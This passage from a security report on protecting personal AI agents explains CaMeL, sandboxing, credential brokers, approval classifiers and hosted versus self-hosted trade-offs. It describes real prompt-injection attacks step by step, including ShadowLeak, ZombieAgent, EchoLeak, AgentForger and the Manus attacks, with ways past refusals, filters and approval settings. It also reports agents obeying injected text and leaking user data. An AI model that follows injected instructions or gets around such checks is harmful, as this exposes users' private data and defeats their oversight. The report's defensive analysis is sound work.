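An interpreter, an ordinary program, carries out the plan line by line. An attacker has sent the owner an email that pretends to be from the plumber. It contains the attacker's address and an instruction to forward her whole mailbox. The quarantined model reads the email but can't forward anything, and the plan has no step for forwarding mail. The most the attacker can do is make the quarantined model return his address instead of the plumber's.

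If CaMeL only separated the two models, the last line would now send him the bank statement. The interpreter therefore labels every value, and a value computed from others inherits their restrictions.

| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| mail | Messages from outside | The owner |
| address | Messages from outside, through the quarantined model | The owner |
| statement | The owner's files | The owner |

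Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the labels and allows or refuses the call. Suppose the email policy allows the agent to send a private file only to people on that file's list of permitted readers. The attacker isn't on the list for the bank statement, so the interpreter refuses the call to send_email, whether or not a model recognized the attack.

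The plumber isn't on the list either, so the interpreter would refuse the call even if his email and address were genuine. The owner would have to add him or approve the message herself. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, propose stricter checks for riskier actions. The agent could list calendar events after a basic check, but it would need confirmation to move a file and stronger approval to send email or money.

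### What the protection costs

Tallam and Miller cite a completion rate of 67% for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the benchmark's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of the attempts with the policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, turning the checks on lowered the rate from 70.8% to 37.5%. The sample is small, but Garby and colleagues also cite another group's test in which CaMeL with policies completed 7 of 21 tasks in the workplace chat app Slack.

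The policies stopped few additional attacks in this test. Across the two models, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the checks off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on. Planning before reading had already defeated most of the attacks, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file that the plan would never include. But the attacks were fixed and not designed for CaMeL. An attacker who knew the design would target the values in the plan, as the false plumber does, so the labels would matter more.

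Peters-Gill and colleagues compared agents with and without CaMeL on industrial maintenance and similar work, leaving its policies off. CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's results before it has seen any, so the researchers had to describe the format of each tool's output in advance.

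Tallam and Miller estimate that CaMeL also roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that a request covering ten emails could take over ten seconds at GPT-4's speed. Current models may be faster, but the quarantined model still has to read each email.

### What still gets through

CaMeL controls which actions an agent takes, but an attacker can still corrupt the agent's answers. In the example of the marketing email that hid a contract deadline, the owner asks whether anything in her mail is urgent, and the plan searches the mailbox and has the quarantined model summarize the results. The injection can no longer mark the contract email as read, because the plan has no such step, but it can still make the quarantined model leave that email out of the summary. The interpreter does not detect the omission, so the owner may miss her deadline.

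The attacker can also supply a false value when the user has asked the agent to rely on outside data. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, that tracks labels more rigorously than CaMeL, and they proved mathematically that its tracking works as specified. Its planning model can also decide in advance to trust particular data, which helped it complete 75% of the attempts with GPT-5.2. Two of 1,296 attack runs succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a bill and pay it, and the attacker had replaced the bill. Blocking every payment based on a file would have stopped both attacks, but it would also have stopped the agent from paying genuine bills.

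An open-ended request weakens the separation between instructions and data. If the owner writes "Sort out whatever the plumber needs", nobody can list the right actions before reading the plumber's message. In one banking task, the user told the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The privileged model wrote a plan with a branch for each tool, so the file's contents determined which tools ran. With policies off, two attacks succeeded this way, even though the model wrote the plan before the file was read.

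CaMeL's label tracking also misses some leaks. For example, a plan might set a note to "rich" and change it to "not rich" only if the owner's balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL leaves the note labelled as public even though it reveals something about the balance. Garby and colleagues found this and other leaks in CaMeL. To exploit this one, an attacker would need the plan to contain such code, but the privileged model writes the plan before it could read the attacker's text, so this looks more like a flaw in the security guarantee than a ready-made attack.

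### Several agents and longer plans

Protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants and had it summarized. The database contained an injection, which survived in the summary. The coordinator then pasted the summary into an instruction telling a messaging agent to send it to a colleague. The messaging agent's privileged model treated the whole instruction as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

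Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives the second agent two separate inputs: an instruction that can't contain anything derived from a tool result, and data that is kept from the agent's privileged model. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo with several agents and 949 attack cases per model. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the test, which used only fixed attacks, provides little evidence of the benefit for the strongest models.

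CaMeL checks a tool call only when the plan reaches it, so an agent might work for an hour before the interpreter blocks the last step. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines every possible path through the plan before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring the agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the privileged model, which can then repair the plan. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

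### The Rule of Two

An owner who uses OpenClaw as it comes can't easily rebuild it around CaMeL, but she can restrict what the agent does in each session. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple guide for this, based partly on Willison's lethal trifecta. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
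- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the developer should use another reliable check. Unlike Willison's test, the rule also covers damage without theft, such as deleted files.

The personal agent has all three. Meta suggests that an email agent like this could read only messages from trusted senders, work without private data, or get approval before writing to anyone new. An agent limited to trusted senders would miss a first message from a new plumber, and one without private data would be of little use for the owner's mail, so approval is the remaining option. Applied strictly, the rule would make the agent ask even before marking an email as read, since that also changes something. Meta acknowledges that users may approve requests blindly and that the rule is a poor fit for agents working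 in the background.

An agent can also change which properties it has during a session. For example, it might research a question on the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files. Meta treats a fresh context as a new session, but this is safe only if nothing untrusted carries over. If the agent saved a stranger's false note about the accountant's address to its memory file, the next session starts with untrusted input.

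## Sandboxes, permissions and limited credentials

Training, filters and designs like CaMeL make a hijack less likely, but the personal agent's owner should still expect one eventually. She can limit in advance how much damage a hijacked agent could do. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, better models and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance of a failure, but the possible damage keeps growing because users give agents more access.

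### Levels of isolation

An owner can isolate an agent in four main ways, which differ mostly in whether the agent shares the host's kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls every program's access to memory, files and the network.

| Level | How it confines the agent | What it still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Process rules | The operating system refuses the agent's commands access to certain files and addresses | The kernel, and any files or local services the rules leave open |
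| Container | The agent gets its own file system and network | The kernel, and any folders the owner shares |
| Virtual machine | The agent gets its own kernel on simulated hardware | The physical computer, the software that simulates the hardware, and shared folders |
| Separate computer | The agent gets its own hardware | The home network, and any accounts logged in on both machines |

Process rules are the lightest option. Claude Code enforces them with Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux, and they also apply to any program the agent's commands start. But they may leave gaps. In Anthropic's instructions for Linux, the filter that blocks one type of local connection between programs is optional. Without it, a confined command might be able to pass a request to an unconfined program on the same machine.

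Security companies disagree about whether a container is enough for OpenClaw. DefectDojo's *Using OpenClaw Without Getting Hacked* recommends a virtual machine or a separate computer, because an attacker can break out of a container through a flaw in the kernel it shares with the host. Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* accepts a hardened, read-only container. A virtual machine provides stronger isolation, but an attacker who has hijacked an agent rarely needs a kernel flaw, because the owner has usually put something worth stealing inside the container or virtual machine with the agent. Across Anthropic's products, the standard isolation software held, but a network filter the company had written itself failed.

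Running an agent in a virtual machine may not confine all of it. Claude Cowork at first ran entirely inside one, with access to a folder the user had chosen and a Claude settings folder. Anthropic later moved the agent loop outside, because Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, and moved local MCP servers outside too. The virtual machine still confined the code that the agent ran, but not those servers. (Cowork sessions now run on the company's own servers by default, according to Anthropic's support pages.)

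Shared folders need their own limits. An attacker could have the agent create a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, inside the shared folder. If the software checks the link's own location instead of its destination, the agent can read files outside the folder. Anthropic recommends following the link first, then checking where it leads. Cowork can also make a shared folder read-only, or allow writing but not deleting.

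The personal agent already runs on a separate computer. This protects the files on its owner's laptop but not her mailbox, because she has logged the agent in to it.

### Limits on files and on network access

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network, because an attacker can use a gap in one restriction to get around the other.

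If the personal agent can write only to its invoice folder but can read the whole disk and contact any server, an injection can make it read an SSH key and send it to the attacker. If the agent has no network access but can write anywhere, an injection can make it add a command to the terminal's startup file. That command later runs outside the sandbox, with full network access.

The harness's settings, memory and instruction files carry the same risk. Zheng and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers planted backdoors in an agent's workspace over several steps. The attacks succeeded 95.5% of the time, even against models that resisted single injections well. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to defences that don't track where the text in sensitive files came from. A simpler protection is to let the agent write only to folders from which no program loads settings or runs commands.

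Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, which runs outside the sandbox and checks each address against a list of approved ones. A filter that covered only web requests would miss other routes, such as the DNS lookups that once leaked data from Claude Code.

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested what happens without these limits. He tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read the machine's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside server. Claude followed this step in 24 of 25 runs. Training to resist outside instructions did not help, because the instruction came from the user. A network block or a sandbox without access to the credentials folder would have stopped the theft.

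### How data leaves through an allowed site

Claude Cowork had a network limit when PromptArmor got it to upload a user's files to Anthropic's own servers. The attack shows what an approved address really permits:

1. The user gives Cowork a folder that contains a malicious file. Hidden in the file are instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account.
2. Claude reads the other files in the folder and calls Anthropic's file-upload service with the attacker's key.
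3. The proxy finds that the destination is on its list and lets the request through.
4. The files arrive in the attacker's account.

Anthropic had treated the list as a set of safe destinations, but concluded that each entry lets the agent use every function available at that address. It added a second proxy that accepts requests to Anthropic's servers only if they include the token issued for that session, so requests with the attacker's key now fail.

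Other popular services have the same weakness. If the personal agent is allowed to contact GitHub, it can write to the attacker's repository as well as its owner's. If it is allowed to contact the company behind its chat app, an injection can give it the login for the attacker's bot and have it send files to the attacker through that bot. The remedy is harder to apply with an ordinary proxy, because web traffic is encrypted and the proxy normally sees only the name of the site. To check which account a request uses, the proxy has to decrypt the request, and its owner then has to protect a program that can read everything the agent sends.

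### Permission prompts and automatic approval

A harness can also ask the user before it runs a risky command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them for approval, so they are willing to object to some kinds of request. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

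Anthropic commissioned an experiment on approval fatigue with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than working developers, but the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

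One remedy is to ask for approval less often. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut the number of approval prompts by 84%, because commands that stay within its limits don't need approval. This figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

The other remedy is automatic approval. In Claude Code's auto mode, one check scans each tool result and adds a warning to the context if the text looks like an injection. A classifier then reviews risky actions before the harness runs them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Instructions on a malicious web page therefore don't reach it directly, and neither do a hijacked agent's arguments that an action is safe.

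The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, and it reconsiders only the actions it has flagged. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, this second look reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous actions through. How many the classifier misses depends heavily on the test:

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
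| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data | 5.7% |
| The 1,053 commands from the experiment with testers | 11% |
| Attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted into recorded sessions | 7%, down from 12% before improvements |

The first row is the closest to ordinary use, but it covers only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode did far worse in an outside test, missing 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous server-administration scenarios.

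In the experiment with testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. People caught six of the 116 it missed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a tired user adds almost no protection beyond the classifier. A careful user might add much more, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

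It is less clear how much automatic review helps against prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks worked on Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, but only 0.09% worked on Anthropic's latest models with approvals switched off, so the models resisted nearly all of them without auto mode. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that automatic review helps. Attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.8% when its own automatic review was on. OpenAI has since updated that review. Auto mode can fail, as the Friendly Fire attack on Claude Code showed, and Anthropic describes it as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

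### Agent identities and credential brokers

If a personal agent uses its owner's logins, every service treats the agent's actions as hers. She can't withdraw the agent's access without disrupting her own, and the logs don't show whether she or the agent sent a message. Giving the agent its own account and keys solves both problems.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance published by the Australian Signals Directorate, illustrates the danger with an invented company whose purchasing agent has broad access to email, contracts and payments. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed each action. A separate identity for the agent would not have prevented this, because the agent was allowed to take all of these actions. The company also needed to give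 that identity fewer rights.

A token can limit what the agent may do, which data it can reach and how long its access lasts. For the invoice request, the agent needs to read mail for a few minutes, but it doesn't need to send or delete mail or change the account's password. The service also has to check the token at each request. In another of the guidance's examples, the system checks a permission only at startup, so the agent keeps using it even after an attacker has taken over one of its components.

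It is less clear whose authority an agent should use when it acts for a person. In an interview summarized in Help Net Security's *Week in review*, Vinay Thakker of KloudStax argues that the agent should run under its own identity, with the person's identity attached. Anthropic likewise expects a mix of the two. With both identities, a service can refuse an action that the person could take but the agent shouldn't.

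A credential broker goes further and keeps the secret away from the agent altogether. The cloud version of Claude Code uses one for GitHub:

1. The agent runs an ordinary command to upload code. Inside the sandbox, it has only a limited credential that works with the broker.
2. The command goes to the broker, which runs outside the sandbox.
3. The broker checks the credential and the request, including whether the upload goes to the branch (the working version of the code) chosen for this session.
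4. If the request passes, the broker adds the real GitHub token and forwards it.

An attacker who takes over the sandbox can't copy the GitHub token and use it later from his own computer. But while he controls the agent, he can still misuse the access in any way the broker's rules allow. If he has the agent add a backdoor to the code and upload it to the permitted branch, the broker will add the token as usual. A mail broker that sends any message the agent writes would protect the owner's password but could still send her bank statement to a stranger. Short-lived tokens have the same limit, because a hijacked agent can keep requesting new ones.

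### A set-up for the personal agent

The owner can combine these controls on the small computer she already has. OpenClaw runs in a virtual machine, and the broker runs outside it on the same computer. The broker is the agent's only connection to the internet. It holds her logins for the mailbox, the chat app and the model provider, and rejects requests that carry anyone else's logins. This setup is a worked example that nobody has tested as a whole.

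| Control | Attack step it cuts | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs in a virtual machine on a computer without her personal files, connected to a guest network | A malicious skill reaches her laptop or her documents | The agent can't manage her other devices, and she fetches the invoices from a shared folder |
| The agent can write only to the invoice folder and a temporary one | An attacker changes settings, skills or startup files so that he can return | She installs skills and changes settings herself |
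| New memory entries wait for her approval | A false note about her accountant's address survives into later sessions | The agent learns her preferences more slowly |
| All traffic goes through the broker | The shell or browser sends data to an attacker's server, or downloads malware | The agent can't browse the web |
| The broker lets the agent read mail and save plain-text drafts, but not send, delete or mark messages | The agent mails out her bank statement or spreads a malicious message | She sends every reply herself |
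| The broker hides login codes and password-reset messages | An attacker uses the mailbox to enter her other accounts | The agent can't help her log in to anything |
| The broker delivers chat messages only to her, with links removed | The agent sends data to the attacker's chat, or hides it in a link | She has to look up web addresses herself |
| The key for the model provider has a daily spending cap | A wasteful skill runs up her bill | The agent may stop in the middle of a long task |
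| She approves memory entries and new skills on the small computer, not by chat | Someone who has taken over her chat account approves his own changes | She has to go to the computer or log in to it separately |
| The computer keeps logs and copies of the workspace outside the virtual machine | An attacker erases his traces or makes recovery difficult | She needs disk space and some practice in restoring a copy |

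The drafts have to be plain text because an image in one could leak data when she opened it, as in the attack on Copilot Cowork. Removing links from chat messages also matters because some chat apps automatically fetch a preview of each link, which could leak data even if she never clicks it.

With this set-up, the agent can still find the plumber's invoice and save it with the others, answer "Anything urgent in my mail?" and draft a reply to the plumber. As with CaMeL, the marketing email can no longer make the agent mark the contract email as read, but it can still keep the contract email out of the summary. Someone posing as the plumber can also still get the wrong address into a draft, and the owner has to notice the mistake before she sends it.

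The biggest loss is web access. She could run a second agent to browse the web from another virtual machine, with no mail, files or logins, and copy its findings to the first agent herself. An attack from a malicious page could then steal little. But if she pastes the findings into a chat with the first agent, it will receive any hidden instructions as a message from her, so she should copy only facts she has read.

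The broker is the hardest part to build, and a mistake in it could undo much of the protection, as Anthropic's experience with its own network filter shows. An owner who can't run one could get much of the benefit by giving the agent its own email address and forwarding only bills and invoices to it. An attacker who hijacked the agent could then read her bills but not the rest of her mail. She would lose the summary of urgent messages, and she would still have to restrict what the agent can send. Zheng and colleagues offer a skill that configures OpenClaw's security settings for people without technical knowledge. It may help a beginner, but it could presumably loosen those settings as well as tighten them, so she would have to trust its source and remove its access afterwards.

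### Official and vendor guidance

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advises against running OpenClaw on an ordinary personal or work computer and recommends treating it as untrusted code that holds lasting credentials. Microsoft says anyone who tries it should use a dedicated virtual machine or separate device, and give the agent its own accounts and no sensitive data. They should also review its saved instructions regularly and expect to rebuild it. Microsoft also notes that a backup of the whole OpenClaw folder includes the credentials, while a backup of only the workspace folder leaves them out.

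The worked set-up follows most of this advice but breaks the rule about data, because the owner's mailbox is sensitive. Only the version with a separate address comes close to following that rule. Microsoft's post also recommends the company's own security products for each control, but the basic advice doesn't depend on them. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* is equally strict and calls OpenClaw a research project that should be run only in a disposable sandbox. Singapore's IMDA, a government agency, is more permissive. Its case study covers individuals as well as companies and supports careful experiments if users add the protections OpenClaw lacks.

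Government agencies from five countries jointly wrote the guidance on agentic AI, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. They tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks without sensitive data, and never to give them broad access. Letting an agent read a private mailbox would go against this advice even with every control in the table. Much of the other advice matches the set-up: agents should not change their own permissions or be able to write to their logs, and owners should extend an agent's access gradually as they learn how it behaves.

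The agencies also recommend requiring both human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions. The experiment with testers suggests that human approval works poorly when prompts are frequent, so an organization would have to reserve it for rare decisions. Agreement among agents also gives little protection if they all read the same malicious email. Auto mode's classifier avoids this problem by not reading tool results, and other reviewing agents could do the same.

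The guidance on identity calls for giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, listing it in a register of trusted agents, and refusing access to any agent that isn't listed. That makes sense for a company with hundreds of agents. At home, separate accounts and a short list of what each agent can do serve the same purpose.

More detailed standards are still in preparation. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a possible NIST project. NIST (2026) asked for comments on how to identify agents, authorize and record their actions, prove which agent did what, and limit prompt injection. It received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In a later post based on those comments, NIST wrote that many of the problems have troubled identity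 systems for decades. In November 2026, the project's web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments and had a summary of the responses but no finished guide.

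## Hosted and self-hosted agents compared

A provider that runs the whole agent can give every customer a sandbox and a credential broker, which few people would build for themselves. Hosted agents have still leaked their customers' data, sometimes in ways the customers could not have detected.

### Leaks from the provider's own servers

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail. The attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, for example in white text on a white background. When the user asks for research on her mail, the agent reads this message along with the others. It then finds a name and home address in another email and sends them to the attacker's server by opening a web address that contains them. The user doesn't click on anything, and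 nothing unusual appears on her screen.

Deep Research refused Radware's first attempts, including one that presented the theft as the user's own request. But ChatGPT displayed parts of its reasoning, which helped the researchers find a way past its restrictions. In the version that worked, they told the agent to encode the personal details first, claiming this was for security, so only a harmless-looking string reached the browsing tool's checks. Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but doesn't say how many it ran.

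In earlier attacks of this kind, the user's browser leaked the data by loading an image. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers sent the data, so a company's web filters and the monitoring software on its computers had nothing to detect. Radware argues that this makes such leaks harder to stop. That is true for customers, but the provider is better placed to stop them than before, because every request passes through servers where the provider can log and block it. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged it on 3 September.

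OpenAI responded to such attacks in part by stopping ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address, so it could open only addresses exactly as given. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains how the same researcher, Zvika Babo, got around this rule. The attacker's email supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT leaked the stolen data by opening the address for each character in turn. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude, which Willison described six months after Radware published its findings, used much the same idea, so a trick known from attacks on one provider can still work on another.

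Babo also made the attack permanent. OpenAI had tried to keep ChatGPT's memory separate from connected accounts by blocking memory in any chat that had already used an account. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use the accounts afterwards. If the user shared a malicious file with ChatGPT, the file could add a rule to memory that made ChatGPT look for an email from the attacker and follow its instructions before answering any question. In another version, ChatGPT sent addresses from the user's inbox to the attacker's server, which then emailed the same attack to those addresses.

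Radware reported these flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that ShadowLeak is not evidence of an attack on real victims. But customers couldn't see such an attack, so their lack of complaints is only weak evidence that none happened. OpenAI would have to search its own logs to find out.

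### Two attacks on Microsoft's Copilot

The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which sent data out through Microsoft Teams, first had to get past a filter for prompt injections. According to *EchoLeak*, Aim Labs did this by wording the attack email as a request to its human recipient. Copilot also removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format.

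The leak happened in the user's own browser, so a company could in principle have seen the request, but it went to Teams, which hardly any company using Microsoft 365 would block or find suspicious. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, and customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. *EchoLeak* calls the attack the first prompt injection used to steal data from a product in real use, but Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, so the only known theft was the researchers' demonstration.

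The Next Web reports that a year later, Varonis researchers combined three bugs in Copilot's company-wide search into another attack, called SearchLeak. One click on a genuine Microsoft link could have given an attacker the user's emails, calendar entries and files.

### Code execution in Manus

In October 2026, Salt Labs published an attack on Manus, a hosted agent that can connect to Gmail. Manus flagged the researchers' first hidden instruction as malicious and warned the user. The researchers concluded that Manus had begun to follow the instruction before a safety check intervened, so they looked for an instruction that the check would catch too late.

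They wrote a short program in an obscure form of JavaScript that uses only a few different characters. Manus ran the program on its server while trying to decode the text, and warned the user only afterwards, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. The program was harmless and Manus is no longer vulnerable to this attack, but a criminal could have used the same method to run a harmful program.

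The possible damage depends on where the code runs. Adversa AI's *Manus Agent Security Risks* says Manus gives each task its own virtual machine in the cloud, but with full administrator rights and unrestricted network access. The separate machine should keep an attacker away from the user's laptop and other customers' tasks. It wouldn't protect the files and accounts available to that task, or stop the attacker from sending data elsewhere.

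A hosted agent can also open its own machine to the internet. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes an attack in which an injection made Manus reveal the address and password of a code editor running on its cloud machine. The attacker could then log in and control it. The researcher reported this in June 2025 through a support email because he could find no other channel. When he published, he still didn't know what Manus would fix.

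### A link that built an agent

ChatGPT's workspace agents are hosted agents that employees create by describing what they want. In July 2026, Zenity Labs published AgentForger, an attack in which one click on a genuine ChatGPT link created an agent that worked for the attacker. The link contained instructions for ChatGPT's agent builder, which carried them out as soon as the page opened.

In the demonstration, the builder connected the new agent to accounts the victim had already linked to ChatGPT, including her email. It switched off the requirement to approve actions in Outlook, scheduled the agent to run every five minutes and started it. On each run, the agent checked her mailbox for new instructions from the attacker and emailed back the results. The attack required the victim to be logged in, with access to workspace agents and at least one linked account.

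OpenAI fixed the flaw four days after Zenity reported it. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* says the company removed the part of the link that carried the instructions and that there was no known abuse. Zenity Labs also blamed the builder for letting a written instruction turn off approvals, and removing that part of the link doesn't change this by itself.

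The mistake closely resembles CVE-2026-25253 in OpenClaw. In both cases, a page acted on information in its own link without asking the user, and one click gave an attacker control of an agent. The main difference was that OpenAI's fix protected every customer at once, whereas each OpenClaw owner had to install an update. Before OpenAI's fix, however, any organization that used workspace agents with linked accounts was vulnerable, according to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider*.

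### One company with many customers' tokens

An attacker who breaks into a provider, or into a company that connects other services, may not need to fool any agent. Companies used Drift, an AI chat agent, to talk to potential customers on their websites. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that gave Drift access to those companies' accounts with other services, including Salesforce, where companies keep customer records.

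According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens. The main account of the thefts that followed is *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025), by Larsen and his colleagues at Google, who investigated them. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that would let them break into other systems.

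The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, which disabled every stolen Salesforce token at once. Eight days later, Larsen and colleagues reported that the thieves had also used Drift's email tokens to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. They advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen. They found no flaw in Salesforce's main platform, and Google's own systems had not been compromised.

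This attack did not use prompt injection. A customer with a strong password, a second login step and well-trained staff could still have lost its data through a token it had given to Drift. It could have limited the damage by giving Drift access to fewer records and keeping passwords out of its customer files.

Agent providers have the same kind of access to ordinary people's accounts. TechRadar cites a 2026 report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 29% to cloud storage and 20% to financial accounts.

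Hosting many customers with one provider doesn't by itself increase each customer's risk. Suppose a provider with a million customers has a 1% chance each year of a breach that exposes all of them. A million people who run their own agents, each with a separate 1% chance of a break-in, face the same individual risk. About 10,000 of them would be victims every year, while in most years none of the provider's customers would be, but occasionally all million would. The actual risks probably differ, because a provider can spend far more on security but also attracts far more capable attackers.

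### One malicious email and three agents

Suppose an attacker sends the owner of the personal agent an email that looks like a newsletter. The email contains hidden instructions for her agent to find her latest bank statement and open a web address containing the account details. She then asks the agent, "Anything urgent in my mail?" The agent can search her mail and open web pages without approval, and its model follows the hidden instructions.

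With a hosted agent, the attacker can reach the user's mailbox and any other accounts she has connected, and perhaps her old chats and saved memories. He normally can't reach files that exist only on her laptop, although Pentera's attack on Claude Desktop shows how an extension can remove this barrier. The web request leaves from the provider's servers, so her home router has no record of it. The provider can detect it, especially if many customers' agents suddenly contact the same unfamiliar server, and can then block that server for everyone. Until the provider acts, the same email can work on any customer with a similar setup. She can disconnect her mailbox in a minute, but only if she knows that something is wrong.

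A self-hosted agent that calls a provider's model reads the same email on the user's own computer, where it may also have access to a shell, a logged-in browser and stored keys. The attacker could ask for access to any of these as well as the bank statement. Bansal, in *Prompt Injection via vCards and Email Enables RCE and Data Exfiltration*, reports that Varonis used a single email to get an OpenClaw agent to forward mock cloud keys and customer data to an outside address.

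Add-on software can make this worse. Rapid7 describes a flaw in AgenticMail, which gives agents their own email addresses. A stranger's email could restart the owner's Claude Code session with permission checks switched off and put the stranger's words into the prompt.

The web request now leaves from her home, where a firewall or proxy could record or block it, though few people run one or read its logs. The model provider also receives the email and produces the tool call, so its filters might stop the attack. But the provider doesn't control the harness, and it can't revoke her mail login or clean her computer. If the weakness is in the model, the provider can improve the model for everyone, but a weakness in the harness remains until the owner installs an update. For example, Imperva found that OpenClaw passed shared contacts and map locations to the model without marking them as untrusted.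 Version 2026.4.23 fixed this for people who installed it.

With the fully local agent, the attacker can reach everything he could with the self-hosted one, and a model small enough for her computer may be more likely to obey him. No model provider sees the email, so nobody outside her home will notice or filter the injection. If she finds it herself, she can disconnect the computer immediately and change any part of the system. If the weakness is in the model, though, she has to wait for someone to publish a better one or restrict what the agent can do.

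An attack on either kind of self-hosted agent usually compromises one household, plus anyone the agent can write to. Keeping agents on separate computers prevents an attacker from stealing everyone's tokens in a single break-in at an agent provider, but it doesn't prevent a large campaign, because the attacker can send the same email to thousands of people.

| | Hosted agent | Self-hosted agent with a provider's model | Fully local agent |
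|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The provider usually runs the agent away from the user's computer | The owner has to set it up; OpenClaw can run commands directly on the machine | As for the self-hosted agent |
| Patching | The provider updates everyone at once, and customers wait for it | The provider updates the model, the owner updates the harness | The owner updates the harness, the model and the program that runs it |
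| Monitoring | The provider can watch all activity; the customer sees what the provider shows her | The owner can record everything on her machine; the provider sees the prompts | The owner alone |
| Credentials | The provider holds tokens for many customers | The owner's machine, often in unencrypted files | As for the self-hosted agent, without a key for a model provider |
| Confidentiality | The provider receives prompts and data from connected accounts | The model provider receives whatever the agent reads | No model provider receives anything; mail and chat companies still hold their messages |
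| Exposure to the internet | The provider's website and servers | The gateway, if the owner opens it | The gateway and the model server, if she opens them |
| Choice of model | Whatever the provider offers | Almost any model, including the strongest hosted ones | Open-weight models that fit her hardware |
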